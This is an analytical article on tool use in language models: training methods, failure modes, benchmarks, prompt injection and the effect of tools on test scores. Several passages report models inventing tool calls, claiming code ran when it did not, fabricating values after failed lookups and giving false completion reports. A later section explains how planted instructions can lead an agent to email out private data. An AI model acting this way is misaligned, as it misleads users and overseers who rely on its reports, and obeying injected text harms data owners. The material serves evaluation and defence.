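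On AIME 2025, ASPO raised Qwen3-8B's average number of code rounds per problem from 1.3 to 3.3 and moved the first call from about token 4,000 to about token 1,000. On one hard problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Lin and Xu read many responses and found no early programs written just to collect the bonus.

Accuracy, however, stayed the same. ASPO is therefore good evidence that developers can change how a model uses code without destabilizing its training, but not that earlier code leads to better answers. Li and colleagues found a similar result. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with a reward for early code based on Lin and Xu's work. The model made about ten tool calls per AIME 2024 problem and scored 70.6%, against 69.2% for text-only reinforcement learning.

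### Models that already reason at length

ReTool started from a model that hadn't been trained for long reasoning. Newer models often have had this training, and they may not use a tool even when the prompt offers one. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 instructions for using Python and then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning. By the end of training, it averaged zero tool calls. Training can only reinforce behavior that the model sometimes produces, and this model never used the tool while reasoning.

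Cheng and colleagues dealt with this by first fine-tuning on carefully chosen recorded sessions. They compared two teacher models that both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025. GPT-OSS-120B wrote many short programs that reused earlier variables, while MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer, self-contained ones and used no tool on a third of the problems. A small model can write a short program more reliably than a long one, and a student with 4 billion parameters learned more from GPT-OSS-120B. Its responses were also much shorter, averaging 37,200 tokens against 68,300.

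It also helped to pick problems on which the teacher did much better with Python than without. The student scored 75.0% on HMMT 2025, another math competition, compared with 69.6% when the problems were picked at random.

Training only on sessions with tools made the student worse at working without them. When Cheng and colleagues took Python away, its score on BeyondAIME fell to 34.1%, from 54.3% before training. The student kept writing programs and made up their output, and 44% of its responses hit the length limit. Mixing text-only solutions into the training data raised the score to 49.0% and had little effect on its results with Python.

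The team then had to decide how many passes the model should make through the recorded sessions before reinforcement learning. After one pass, their 30-billion-parameter model called Python often but badly. After eight, it used the results well. After sixteen, it scored higher still on single attempts but had begun to copy the teacher's quirks, such as very long responses. Reinforcement learning succeeded only from the eight-pass version and collapsed from the other two, even though the sixteen-pass version had the best score beforehand. Training also collapsed when the team used each batch of sessions for four updates, and became stable when every update used new sessions.

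The finished 4-billion-parameter model, TRICE-4B, scored 96.7% on AIME 2025 with Python, while the original model had scored 82.5% with text-only reasoning. On BeyondAIME, TRICE-4B scored 71.3% with Python and 58.5% without it. Its text-only score on that test was higher than the original model's.

### Searching over sessions

Li and colleagues developed DART, a training method that doesn't need recorded sessions. During training, the model first writes two ordinary solutions, and DART then searches them for places where code might help. The candidates are the ends of clauses where the model is most uncertain about the next token, excluding the last fifth of each solution. At a promising place, DART inserts a short hint that ends with the opening of a code block, so the model has to write a program. The sandbox runs the program, and the model continues from the result. Three rounds, each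 adding two continuations, give a tree with eight complete solutions.

The tree also shows which part of a solution helped. Let r(s) be the share of correct answers among all solutions that pass through segment s. The advantage of the segment is:

A(s) = [r(s) − r(whole tree)] + [r(s) − r(parent segment)]

Suppose half the solutions in the tree are correct, and one opening passage has three continuations. The original text fails, and one of the two continuations with code succeeds, so the opening has a value of 1/3. The successful continuation gets (1 − 1/2) + (1 − 1/3), or 1.17, and the two failed ones get −0.83 each. The opening gets −0.33 because solutions that begin with it do worse than average. GRPO would have given the opening and the ending of the successful session the same credit.

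Li and colleagues trained on 2,795 hard math problems. After training, the model called Python without any hints, about 11 times per AIME 2024 problem. The scores for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, in percent, were:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 46.4 | 66.0 |
| Text-only reinforcement learning | 69.2 | 61.5 | 65.5 |
| DART, with Python | 73.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 |

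Most of the gain in math came from training without any tool, and the length limit probably explains much of it. Li and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens per response, and the untrained model scored 46.4% on AIME 2025. Cheng and colleagues allowed 80,000, and the same untrained model scored 82.5%. Much of what the model learned in Li and colleagues' training may therefore have been how to finish sooner. Compared with text-only training, Python added about four points on each math test and almost nothing on the science questions.

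### Writing code now and running it later

Most harnesses run a program as soon as the model finishes writing it. For the sales file, the model might write a function that converts currencies, then reason about which exchange rates to use, before it needs to run anything. A harness that runs the function definition immediately interrupts that reasoning with an empty result.

*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write several pieces of code and then generate a separate token to run them all together. The training method also adds a term that treats the decision to run code separately from the choice of the next word. Among 768 responses from Qwen3-8B, unexpected tool results interrupted the reasoning in 4.98% when code ran immediately and in 0.68% when the model chose when to run it.

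Averaged over six math benchmarks, the full method beat the strongest alternative by 1.87 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 2.16 for one with 4 billion and 2.53 for one with 8 billion. The delay alone improved an existing method called SimpleTIR by 1.8 to 2.7 points across the three sizes, but it lowered the average score of another, DAPO, for the two smaller models. All the models ran with their long-reasoning mode switched off, so the gains may not carry over to models like those Cheng and colleagues trained.

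### Examples that disappear during training

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, went back to putting examples in the prompt, but only temporarily. Each prompt contains three worked examples of tool use at the start of reinforcement learning, then two, and finally none, by which time the model should be able to call the tool by itself. The method needs only a few written examples instead of thousands of recorded sessions. A correct answer accounts for 80% of the reward, and following the format, which includes using the search tool, accounts for the other 20%.

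On five sets of questions that required search, the method averaged 40.2% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 49.1% for 7 billion and 51.8% for 14 billion. Ye and colleagues list Search-R1 at 31.1% and 38.2% for the two smaller sizes. Those scores are identical to the ones Jin and colleagues published for Search-R1 using their old copy of Wikipedia. Ye and colleagues' model searched Google, so some of the difference is probably due to the search engine.

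The results depended heavily on the schedule for removing examples. When Ye and colleagues added a one-example stage between the stages with two examples and none, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 75.4% to 20.8%. The model had learned to stop searching too early. A method this sensitive may need a lot of trial and error before it works with a new tool.

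They also trained Qwen3-8B to use Python this way, and it scored 64.1% on AIME 2024 and 51.7% on AIME 2025. They compare this with 67.0% and 49.3% for ReTool, which they list as another Qwen3-8B result. But Feng and colleagues reported those scores for their 32-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from the effects of model size and generation.

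## How tool use goes wrong

A well-trained model can report wrong monthly totals after a session that ends with a successful call. Suppose one branch of the company writes its dates as 14/03/2025, while the rest of `sales.csv` uses 2025-03-14. Current versions of pandas expect every date to follow the format of the first one, so the column stays as text and the three-line program stops with an error. The model reads the error and changes the program:

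```python
df["date"] = pd.to_datetime(df["date"], errors="coerce")
print(df.groupby(df["date"].dt.to_period("M"))["amount"].sum())
```

The `errors="coerce"` setting replaces each unreadable date with a blank, and `groupby` leaves out rows with a blank date. If the branch has 1,200 of the 40,000 rows, the totals omit 3% of the sales. The program runs and prints twelve plausible lines, which the model copies correctly. Error messages often help a model fix its code, but here the fix hid the problem. Comparing the sum of the twelve totals with the sum of the whole `amount` column would have revealed the omission.

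Tool use can fail at other stages too:

| Failure | Example with the sales file | How someone could notice |
|---|---|---|
| No call when one is needed | The model guesses the totals from the first few rows | The record has no call |
| Needless call | The model runs Python to add 2 and 3 | The record has a call that adds nothing |
| Wrong tool | The model retrieves the 30 best-matching rows instead of running code | The result covers only part of the file |
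| Wrong inputs | The model asks the database for 2024 instead of 2025 | The call is valid but has the wrong year |
| Code that answers another question | The program drops rows with unreadable dates | The monthly totals don't add up to the file's total |
| Misread result | The model reports March's total as May's | The reply doesn't match the output |
| Invented call | The model says it ran a program, but nothing ran | The record has no call |

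A harness can catch some of these failures automatically, but it can't detect from the record alone that a program answered the wrong question, because that depends on what the user wanted and what the file contains.

### Missing, needless and misdirected calls

Some models skip tools they need. For example, a small Qwen model stopped calling Python altogether during reinforcement learning. Needless calls usually just waste time and tokens, but they can also mislead users. OpenAI tests its models for a behavior it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which it classes as deceptive and found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

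A model can also call a tool that doesn't exist. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 322 calls across ten models that named a nonexistent tool or broke a tool's schema, for example by including an input the schema doesn't declare. Models invented tools 34 times when they wrote calls as unconstrained JSON, but only 3 times through the other interface tested. A model with 675 billion parameters did no better than models with 7 or 8 billion.

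Coding agents make many such mistakes. *StateMirror* (2026) confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls among 120,801 actions in a sample of coding sessions, or about 8%. The harness rejected about half of these calls, and the rest failed when they ran. Four in five of the sampled sessions had failed, so the rate in ordinary use may well be lower.

Calls to nonexistent tools are fairly easy to fix because the harness has a list of the valid ones. The system in *ToolRLA* (2026) puts this list in the prompt and repeats it in the error message when the model calls an unknown tool. About 5% of its recorded training sessions show a model recovering from such an error. Together with reinforcement learning, these steps cut invented calls from about 8% to under 1%, though the figures don't separate the effect of each step.

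A valid call with a wrong input is harder to catch. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested how often such a mistake leads to a wrong answer. Seven models did the same tasks twice with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. In one run, the software secretly changed an input in the first call before running it, for example from London to Manchester. The change raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In runs where every call, including the altered one, ran without an error, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

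The models could have noticed the odd result and called the tool again, but they rarely did. They were older models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini, and the harness didn't give them the tools' input schemas. Current models probably recover more often, but the test shows that a clean result is weak evidence that the input was right.

### When a tool fails but reports success

The lost sales rows are dangerous mainly because nothing shows that they are missing. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how much such a signal matters. They made Gemini 2.5 Flash request an exact value, such as an account balance, from a tool that always returned something unusable. The model should have reported that the lookup failed. In 14.1% of 688 cases, it instead gave a value or made up a reason for refusing, such as a policy.

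The model never did this when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success, the rate depended on what was wrong with the result: 45.3% when the tool replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 23.3% when the value was garbled, 8.1% when the result was empty and 3.5% when it was cut off. The highest figures may overstate the danger, because Sethi and colleagues also count replies that repeat the garbled text as the balance, and few users would believe a balance of "#Zx!!". An empty result reported as a balance of zero, or as a month of zero sales, is much more convincing.

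Adding one instruction, to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, cut the overall rate to 0.87%. Sethi and colleagues found the same problem in three other models. The instruction alone wouldn't have corrected the sales totals, because the model had no sign that anything was missing. The program would first have had to print how many rows it had dropped.

Models also misreport tool results that are complete and correct. *ToolHACE* (2026) includes a dataset that marks the exact words in a reply that contradict the tool's result, leave out something important or add an unsupported claim. Software trained to detect made-up statements in ordinary text did poorly on these replies, and had to be trained on examples with tools to detect the errors effectively.

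### Claims about code that never ran

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research lab Transluce in 2025, describes a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no access to a code tool but often claimed to have run code. In one conversation, the model said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. When users questioned such claims, it defended them by inventing more details. Transluce suggested that one cause was the removal of the model's earlier reasoning from the context. When a user asks how the model got a number, it then has no record of how it did so, and a plausible explanation is easy to generate.

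The harness can also cause invented calls. Gurram found that models reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of sessions, depending on the model. In nearly all the proprietary models' sessions where no tool ran, the model wrote a call and a final answer in the same response. The harness didn't stop the model at the end of the call, and then accepted the answer without running anything. One Qwen model made calls in 61% of sessions with this harness and in 93.5% with its native call format.

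Current models misreport their own work much less often, at least in their developers' tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, the model's final report clearly contradicted its actions in 0.18% of training sessions, or about one in 550, compared with 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 in the same training environments. The true rate is probably higher because the classifier used to detect these contradictions flags only clear-cut cases.

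OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, such as claims that work was finished or that tests had run. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made such false claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the task needed a search tool that was unavailable, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. If the product shows the harness's record of calls, users can check whether any code ran without relying on the model's report.

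### Testing calls, conversations and final states

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests tool use by comparing a model's call with an expected one. It breaks the call into its parts, so the order of named inputs doesn't matter. This works well when a request has one right tool and one right set of inputs, such as looking up the euro exchange rate for March 2025, but badly for a program that calculates the monthly totals, because two correct programs may have hardly a line in common. A later version adds longer tasks and checks the state of the system after the calls run.

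The expected calls can also be wrong. Gurram audited 945 tasks from another benchmark and found that the expected calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of them.

In tau-bench, a language model plays a customer, for example one who wants to return a purchase. The system being tested has to talk to the customer, follow the company's written rules and use tools to change the company's records. The benchmark then checks whether the database ended up in the right state, so a system can pass with different conversations and different orders of calls. But a state check can't score an answer to a question about the sales file, because answering it changes no records.

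A lenient check of the written answer can be worse than no check. Gurram scored 306 sessions by Gemini 2.0 Flash in two ways. A text match, which looked for words from a short description of the task, accepted 63.4% of the answers. A program that checked the tool calls, their inputs and the reported values accepted 5.6%. The model ran no tool in 94% of the sessions, but its invented weather reports named the right city, so they could pass the text match.

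*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Toolathlon, a benchmark that checks the final state of real applications. It has 108 tasks across 32 applications, including Google Calendar, an online shop and the course software Canvas. In one task, the system has to find students' homework in an email inbox, run each Python file and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in Canvas. If a student submitted more than once, only the latest version counts. The inbox and the course already contain realistic data when the task starts, and a script written for that task checks the result. Each task took a graduate student about four to six hours to build.

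In Toolathlon, all the models made calls that failed when they ran, but the number of these errors didn't predict a model's overall success. Calls to nonexistent tools seemed to matter more, and the leading models made few of them. Very long tool results appeared in roughly 15% to 35% of sessions, depending on the model, and most models succeeded less often in those sessions. Li and colleagues note that many of these tasks were simple, such as comparing prices, but the models got stuck reading the output.

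### Pass^k and repeated success

A company that totals its sales every month needs a system that works every time. Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, doesn't measure this. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If evaluators make n attempts at a task and c are correct, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all correct. If a system solves a task in two of three attempts, its pass@3 is 100% and its pass^3 is 0%. The agent competition CAR-bench uses pass^3 to measure "deployment-ready consistency, not average performance".

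Anthropic ran its models three times on Toolathlon Verified, a June 2026 version with corrected tasks and checkers. The table gives the results in percent, with the best score from the original 2025 test for comparison. The last column shows what pass^3 would be if every task had the same chance of success and all attempts were independent.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^3 with equal chances |
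|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (original tasks) | 38.6 | 51.9 | 20.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9 | 88.0 | 71.3 | 51.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8 | 81.5 | 73.1 | 47.1 |

If Fable 5.1 were equally likely to solve every task, it would solve about 47% of them (0.778³) on all three attempts. It actually solved 73.1%, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks. Of the 108 tasks, it solved 79 every time, 6 twice, 3 once and 20 never. Those 20 tasks account for 60 of its 72 failures.

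Rerunning Fable 5.1 on a failed task would therefore rarely have helped. Opus 4.8 was less consistent but failed all three attempts on only 13 tasks, so a user who can recognize a correct result and doesn't mind retrying might do better with the older model. For unattended jobs, Fable 5.1 looks slightly better, though a gap of two tasks could easily be chance.

Some of the 20 failures may not be the model's fault. A task with a faulty checker fails every time, and Anthropic left a small number of known faults in place. Its safety classifiers also stopped four of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts, and these counted as failures. Three attempts are also too few to detect rare errors. A system that fails a task 1% of the time still passes all three attempts 97% of the time.

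### Prompt injection

Unlike the failures described so far, prompt injection is deliberate. An attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email, an uploaded file or the output of a tool, hoping that the model will follow it as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a company's internal messages. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox and the attack works, the system forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing which of them use such a system.

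The attack is possible because the model receives instructions and data in one stream of tokens. When pandas reads the sales file, it treats everything in the product column as data, because its instructions are in a separate program. But when a language model reads a product name containing a request to an AI assistant, that request is in the same context as the user's own. Special tokens mark which text came from a tool, and developers train models to give that text less authority. But this is learned behavior, and a cleverly worded passage may overcome it.

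Running code can limit the model's exposure to planted text. If the program returns only twelve totals, text in the product column never reaches the model. That text does reach the model if the program first prints a few rows to show what the file looks like.

The danger is greatest when a system has private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out, a combination Willison has called the "lethal trifecta". Suppose a system has the company's sales figures, looks up exchange rates on the web and can send email. Each ability is useful and fairly harmless alone, but together they let an attacker steal the sales figures by planting an instruction on the exchange-rate page that tells the system to email them out. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this theft, but a planted instruction can still make a system that can't send data out delete files or report false totals.

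### How often attacks succeed

The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks that people submitted in public competitions. The attacks are meant to make a system steal or destroy data, damage a computer or send money. The results below are the estimated percent chance that at least one attack succeeds within the given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
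|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in that setting, 0.3% of the time in coding and never in other tool use. OpenAI reports 15-attempt success rates of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, on a nearly identical set of attacks. The companies used different safeguards in these tests, so small differences between their models mean little.

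A fixed set of attacks can make a system look safer than it is, since real attackers adapt. Anthropic therefore also used attacking software that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios themselves. This gives the attacker an advantage that few real ones have. The attacker made 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use. The browser test instead used 10 attempts per scenario with attacks developed against an older Claude model. The results for Fable 5.1 were:

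| Setting | Successful attempts | With extra safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Coding was nearly the safest setting on the fixed benchmark but by far the most vulnerable in this test, so how settings rank for safety depends heavily on the attacker. The number of attempts matters just as much. With the extra safeguards, the stronger attacker failed in seven of every eight attempts but still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios.

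The coding figures also depend on more than one model. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request as possible hacking, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this safeguard sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on that model. The 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered may have contained weaker attacks, so the result doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest.

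### Training, filters, permissions and approval

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that keeps producing new injections. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold drop that requires nothing from the user. But if each attack has an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. The training also may not protect against kinds of attack that GPT-Red never found.

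Filters add a separate check. Anthropic's filters inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. They cut successful attacks by more than three quarters in the coding tests but made no difference in the computer-use tests. The browser test added a classifier that checks the model's actions, and no attack got past both checks. However, filters can also flag harmless material, such as a security manual that discusses prompt injection.

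Permission limits work even when the model follows a planted instruction. If the system has read-only access to the sales database and its sandbox has no network access, the model can't change the records or run code that sends them to a stranger. This holds only if no other tool, such as email or a web browser, can send data out. These limits also reduce what the system can do. A developer can recover some of that ability by splitting the work, so that one session looks up exchange rates on the web without the sales file, and another session with the file receives only the twelve numbers. The harness should check that they are numbers before passing them on.

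Requiring user approval lets the system keep a dangerous ability while a person decides when it is used. OpenAI gives its models a policy that lists when to ask for approval, for example before making purchases or sending certain messages. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, which is a broader test than prompt injection. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and all harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, harmful outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks didn't fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

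A prompt can tell the model to ask for the user's approval, but an injected instruction may tell it not to. Approval is more reliable when the harness blocks a call until the user agrees. People who see too many requests stop reading them, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. The request also has to show what the call will do. A user who asked for a sales report and sees only "Send email?" will probably click yes, but showing the unknown address and the attached copy of `sales.csv` gives them a chance to stop it.

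## How much tools change test scores

An evaluator can measure what tools add by giving a model the same test twice, once with tools and once without. Anthropic did this on five tests for the September 2026 system card of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share weights. The effect of tools ranged from a gain of 43.6 points on a chart-reading test to a slight loss on a test with professional documents.

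| Test | Tools | What the score measures | Runs | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (reading charts) | Code in a container, image cropping | Answers within the accepted range, % | 5 | 42.6 | 86.2 |
| BenchCAD (rebuilding machine parts as code) | Code in a container, image cropping | Volume overlap, from 0 to 1 | 5 | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Web search, page fetching, code execution, code mode | Correct answers, % | 5 | 60.9 | 65.0 |
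| ArXivMath (research mathematics) | Not specified | Correct answers, % | 4 | 91.33 | 93.88 |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | Code in a container, image cropping | Grading criteria met, % | 5 | 85.4 | 85.1 |

Mythos 5.1 took the mathematics test, and Fable 5.1 took the others. The five runs for Humanity's Last Exam are Anthropic's default number.

These five tests aren't a representative sample, because a test can have scores both with and without tools only if a model can attempt it without them. In OSWorld 2.0, for example, the system operates a Linux computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, which a model without tools can't do. The table therefore leaves out the kind of work in which tools matter most. It also leaves out tests that Anthropic ran only without tools, such as multilingual knowledge questions, on which Fable 5.1 already scored 94.0%.

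### Reading charts and rebuilding parts

Surge AI's Chartography has 100 tasks on specialized charts, such as wind roses, candlestick charts and Kaplan–Meier curves, which show how many patients survive over time. Experts set a range of acceptable answers for each chart, because some charts can be read more precisely than others.

Code might help so much here because a program can measure pixels. Suppose the user has lost the file and wants January's total from a picture of the monthly sales chart. The vertical axis runs from zero to $500,000 over 800 pixels, so each pixel is worth $625. A model that only looks at the picture may answer "about $400,000". A program can find the top of the January bar, 642 pixels above zero, and multiply to get $401,250, within $40 of the true total. Cropping might help the model read small print, because many systems shrink a large image before the model sees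 it.

That explanation is plausible but untested. The model got the container and the cropping tool together, so the 43.6 points can't be divided between them. Separating their effects would take one run with only the cropping tool and another with only the container.

BenchCAD asks for more than a reading. The model gets pictures of a machine part from several angles and has to write a program in CadQuery, a Python library for solid shapes, that builds the part. The grader divides space into small cubes and compares the two shapes:

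overlap = volume that both shapes fill / volume that at least one shape fills

A perfect copy scores 1. A plain block that is 10% too long in one direction scores 1/1.1, or 0.91, and one that is 10% too large in all three directions scores 1/1.1³, or 0.75. An average of 0.843 is far above 0.437, but it still means that many parts have visible errors.

Without tools, the model still writes a program in this test, but it can't run the program or look at the shape. With tools, it can fix a crash, render its part from the same angles as the pictures, notice that a hole is on the wrong side, and try again. Anthropic cites this visual checking as one reason scores rise so much when the model has tools and more computing time. That explanation fits what Tong and colleagues found on simpler problems, where writing code made no difference to accuracy until an interpreter ran it. But the card includes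 no run in which the model could execute its program without viewing the result, so we can only guess how much the viewing contributes.

### Professional documents

With the same container and cropping tool, the score on GDP.pdf fell by 0.3 points. Surge AI built this test too, from 100 real prompts and PDFs in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. A task might require finding a clause in nested exhibits or reconciling figures across quarterly filings. Another model judges what share of the expert criteria each answer meets.

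Perhaps Fable 5.1 already reads these pages well, and the criteria it misses depend on judgment about what matters in a contract, which a sharper picture of the page wouldn't improve. Some criteria may also be so vague or strict that hardly any answer meets them. Nobody has tested either explanation, and the older Fable 5 did improve with tools, from 82.7% to 87.1%.

Fable 5 once gained much more from tools. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, gives earlier scores of 72.7% without Python tools and 87.6% with them. The score with tools has hardly changed since, but the score without them has risen by ten points, so the apparent benefit has fallen from 14.9 points to 4.4. The model is the same, so something in the test must have changed. One possible cause is the treatment of large files. Anthropic now shortens any PDF that is too big to send to the model, whereas Surge AI drops it. It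 is unclear whether the earlier run also dropped such files. If it did, the model without tools had to answer without the document, while the model with tools could open it in the container.

thezvi also sets these figures beside a score of 29.8% for Fable 5 and credits the improvement to Anthropic's own harness and the Python tools. Most of the jump from 29.8% to 72.7% probably has a duller cause. The 29.8% is a strict pass rate, which counts an answer only if it meets every criterion. In September, Anthropic reported the average share of criteria met, and it likely did so earlier as well. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria scores zero by the first method and 90% by the second, with no change in model or tools.

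### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, some of them with images. The questions are meant to be hard even for specialists and impossible to answer with a quick web search. The second requirement should limit how much a search tool helps, though a longer search may find a useful formula or an obscure fact, and code can do any heavy calculation. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam.

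The gain of 4.1 points equals about 100 questions. To see whether chance could produce it, one can compare the gain with its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. For two scores p₁ and p₂, each from n independent attempts, this is:

standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

The gain from 0.609 to 0.650 is small but almost certainly real. It is 4.1 points, about three times the standard error, which is about 1.4 points with n = 2,500. That standard error is a cautious estimate because it ignores the repeated runs and the fact that both versions answered the same questions.

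The gain from tools also seems to be shrinking. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarizes Anthropic's tests of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. From that model to Fable 5.1, the score without tools rose by 4.1 points and the score with tools by only 0.3. The newer model may know, or be able to work out, more of what the older one had to look up. Some of the decline in the gain may also come from a tighter token limit. In the runs with tools, the older model could use up to three million tokens per question, and the harness periodically condensed the earlier text. Fable 5.1 had a limit of one million and no condensing.

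Chart reading shows a similar pattern across models. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest score without tools (29.6%) and gained 53.4 points with them, Fable 5 started at 36.6% and gained 47.6 points, and Fable 5.1 gained the least. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements in the November models, so the benefit of chart tools may have fallen further. But better vision may also help a model use its image crops, which would raise scores both with and without tools.

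### Five attempts in mathematics

Mythos 5.1's score on the mathematics benchmark ArXivMath rose modestly with tools, from 91.33% to 93.88%. Each month, ArXivMath takes problems from the abstracts of new research papers and keeps those with a final answer that can be checked. The June 2026 set has 49 problems, and four runs give 196 attempts with tools and 196 without. The model got 179 right without tools and 184 with them, a difference of five.

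With n = 196, the same formula gives a standard error of 2.6 points, slightly more than the gain of 2.55. The 95% confidence interval for the true effect runs from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of about 7.7.

Even this range may be too narrow, because the 196 attempts aren't independent. As on Toolathlon, failures cluster in certain problems. On another test, Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic found that a given model solved two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. If tools turned four failures on one mathematics problem into four successes, that problem would account for four of the five extra correct attempts. But both versions of the system faced the same 49 problems, which removes some of the luck from the comparison. Results for each problem would show which effect is larger.

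Tools had little room to raise the score on this test. Mythos 5.1 failed only 17 attempts without tools, so a perfect tool could have added at most 8.7 points. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's training data may include some of the June abstracts that the problems came from. If so, the model may have seen some answers, which would raise its scores both with and without tools and leave fewer failures for a tool to fix.

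Tools removed 76% of the wrong answers in chart reading, 29% in mathematics and 10% on Humanity's Last Exam. The proportional reduction in errors was larger in mathematics than on Humanity's Last Exam, even though the mathematics score rose by fewer points. But the mathematics figure represents only five of 17 wrong answers, so the improvement may be due to chance.

### Tools can change which model wins

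The system card also has paired scores for two other models. All the figures below are percentages except BenchCAD's.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography, without tools | 42.6 | 36.6 | 29.6 |
| Chartography, with tools | 86.2 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| BenchCAD, without tools | 0.437 | 0.376 | 0.366 |
| BenchCAD, with tools | 0.843 | 0.675 | 0.821 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 60.9 | 57.8 | 56.6 |
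| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.0 | 63.8 | 63.6 |
| GDP.pdf, without tools | 85.4 | 82.7 | 83.4 |
| GDP.pdf, with tools | 85.1 | 87.1 | 85.5 |

On BenchCAD, tools raised Fable 5's score by 0.299 and Opus 5's by 0.455. Fable 5 scored 0.010 higher than Opus 5 without tools, but 0.146 lower with them.

Without tools, the lead is so small that the two models are about equal. Anthropic used a random 1,000 of the test's 17,900 parts and says that scores on this subset have usually come within 0.01 of those on the full set. With tools, Opus 5 is clearly better, a difference that someone choosing a model for design work could not have seen from the scores without tools. We don't know why Opus 5 gained so much more. It may compare its renders with the pictures more carefully or keep revising for longer, and reading the records of its tool calls might reveal which.

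The change in ranking looks even larger on GDP.pdf, where the order of all three models reverses. Fable 5.1 goes from first to last and Fable 5 from last to first. I wouldn't put weight on this reversal, because the gaps are under three points on 100 documents and Fable 5's score without tools differed by ten points between two reports.

Tools can also bring models' scores closer together. In chart reading, the gap between the best and worst of the three models falls from 13 points to 3.2, perhaps because a program that counts pixels makes up for weaker vision. On BenchCAD, though, the gap grows from 0.071 to 0.168. A test without tools is therefore an unreliable guide to how models will rank with them, and it can overstate or understate the gap between models.

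A simpler mistake in comparisons between companies is to set one model's score with tools beside another's without. On ArXivMath, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.73% without tools. Mythos 5.1 leads it by 4.6 points when neither model has tools, and by 7.2 points when only Mythos 5.1 has them. The error is larger on Humanity's Last Exam. In a table from R&D World, GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% without tools, 15.4 points behind Mythos Preview under the same conditions. Using Mythos Preview's score with tools would have widened the gap to 23.3 points, with the extra 7.9 points due entirely to the unequal conditions.

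### What the extra points cost

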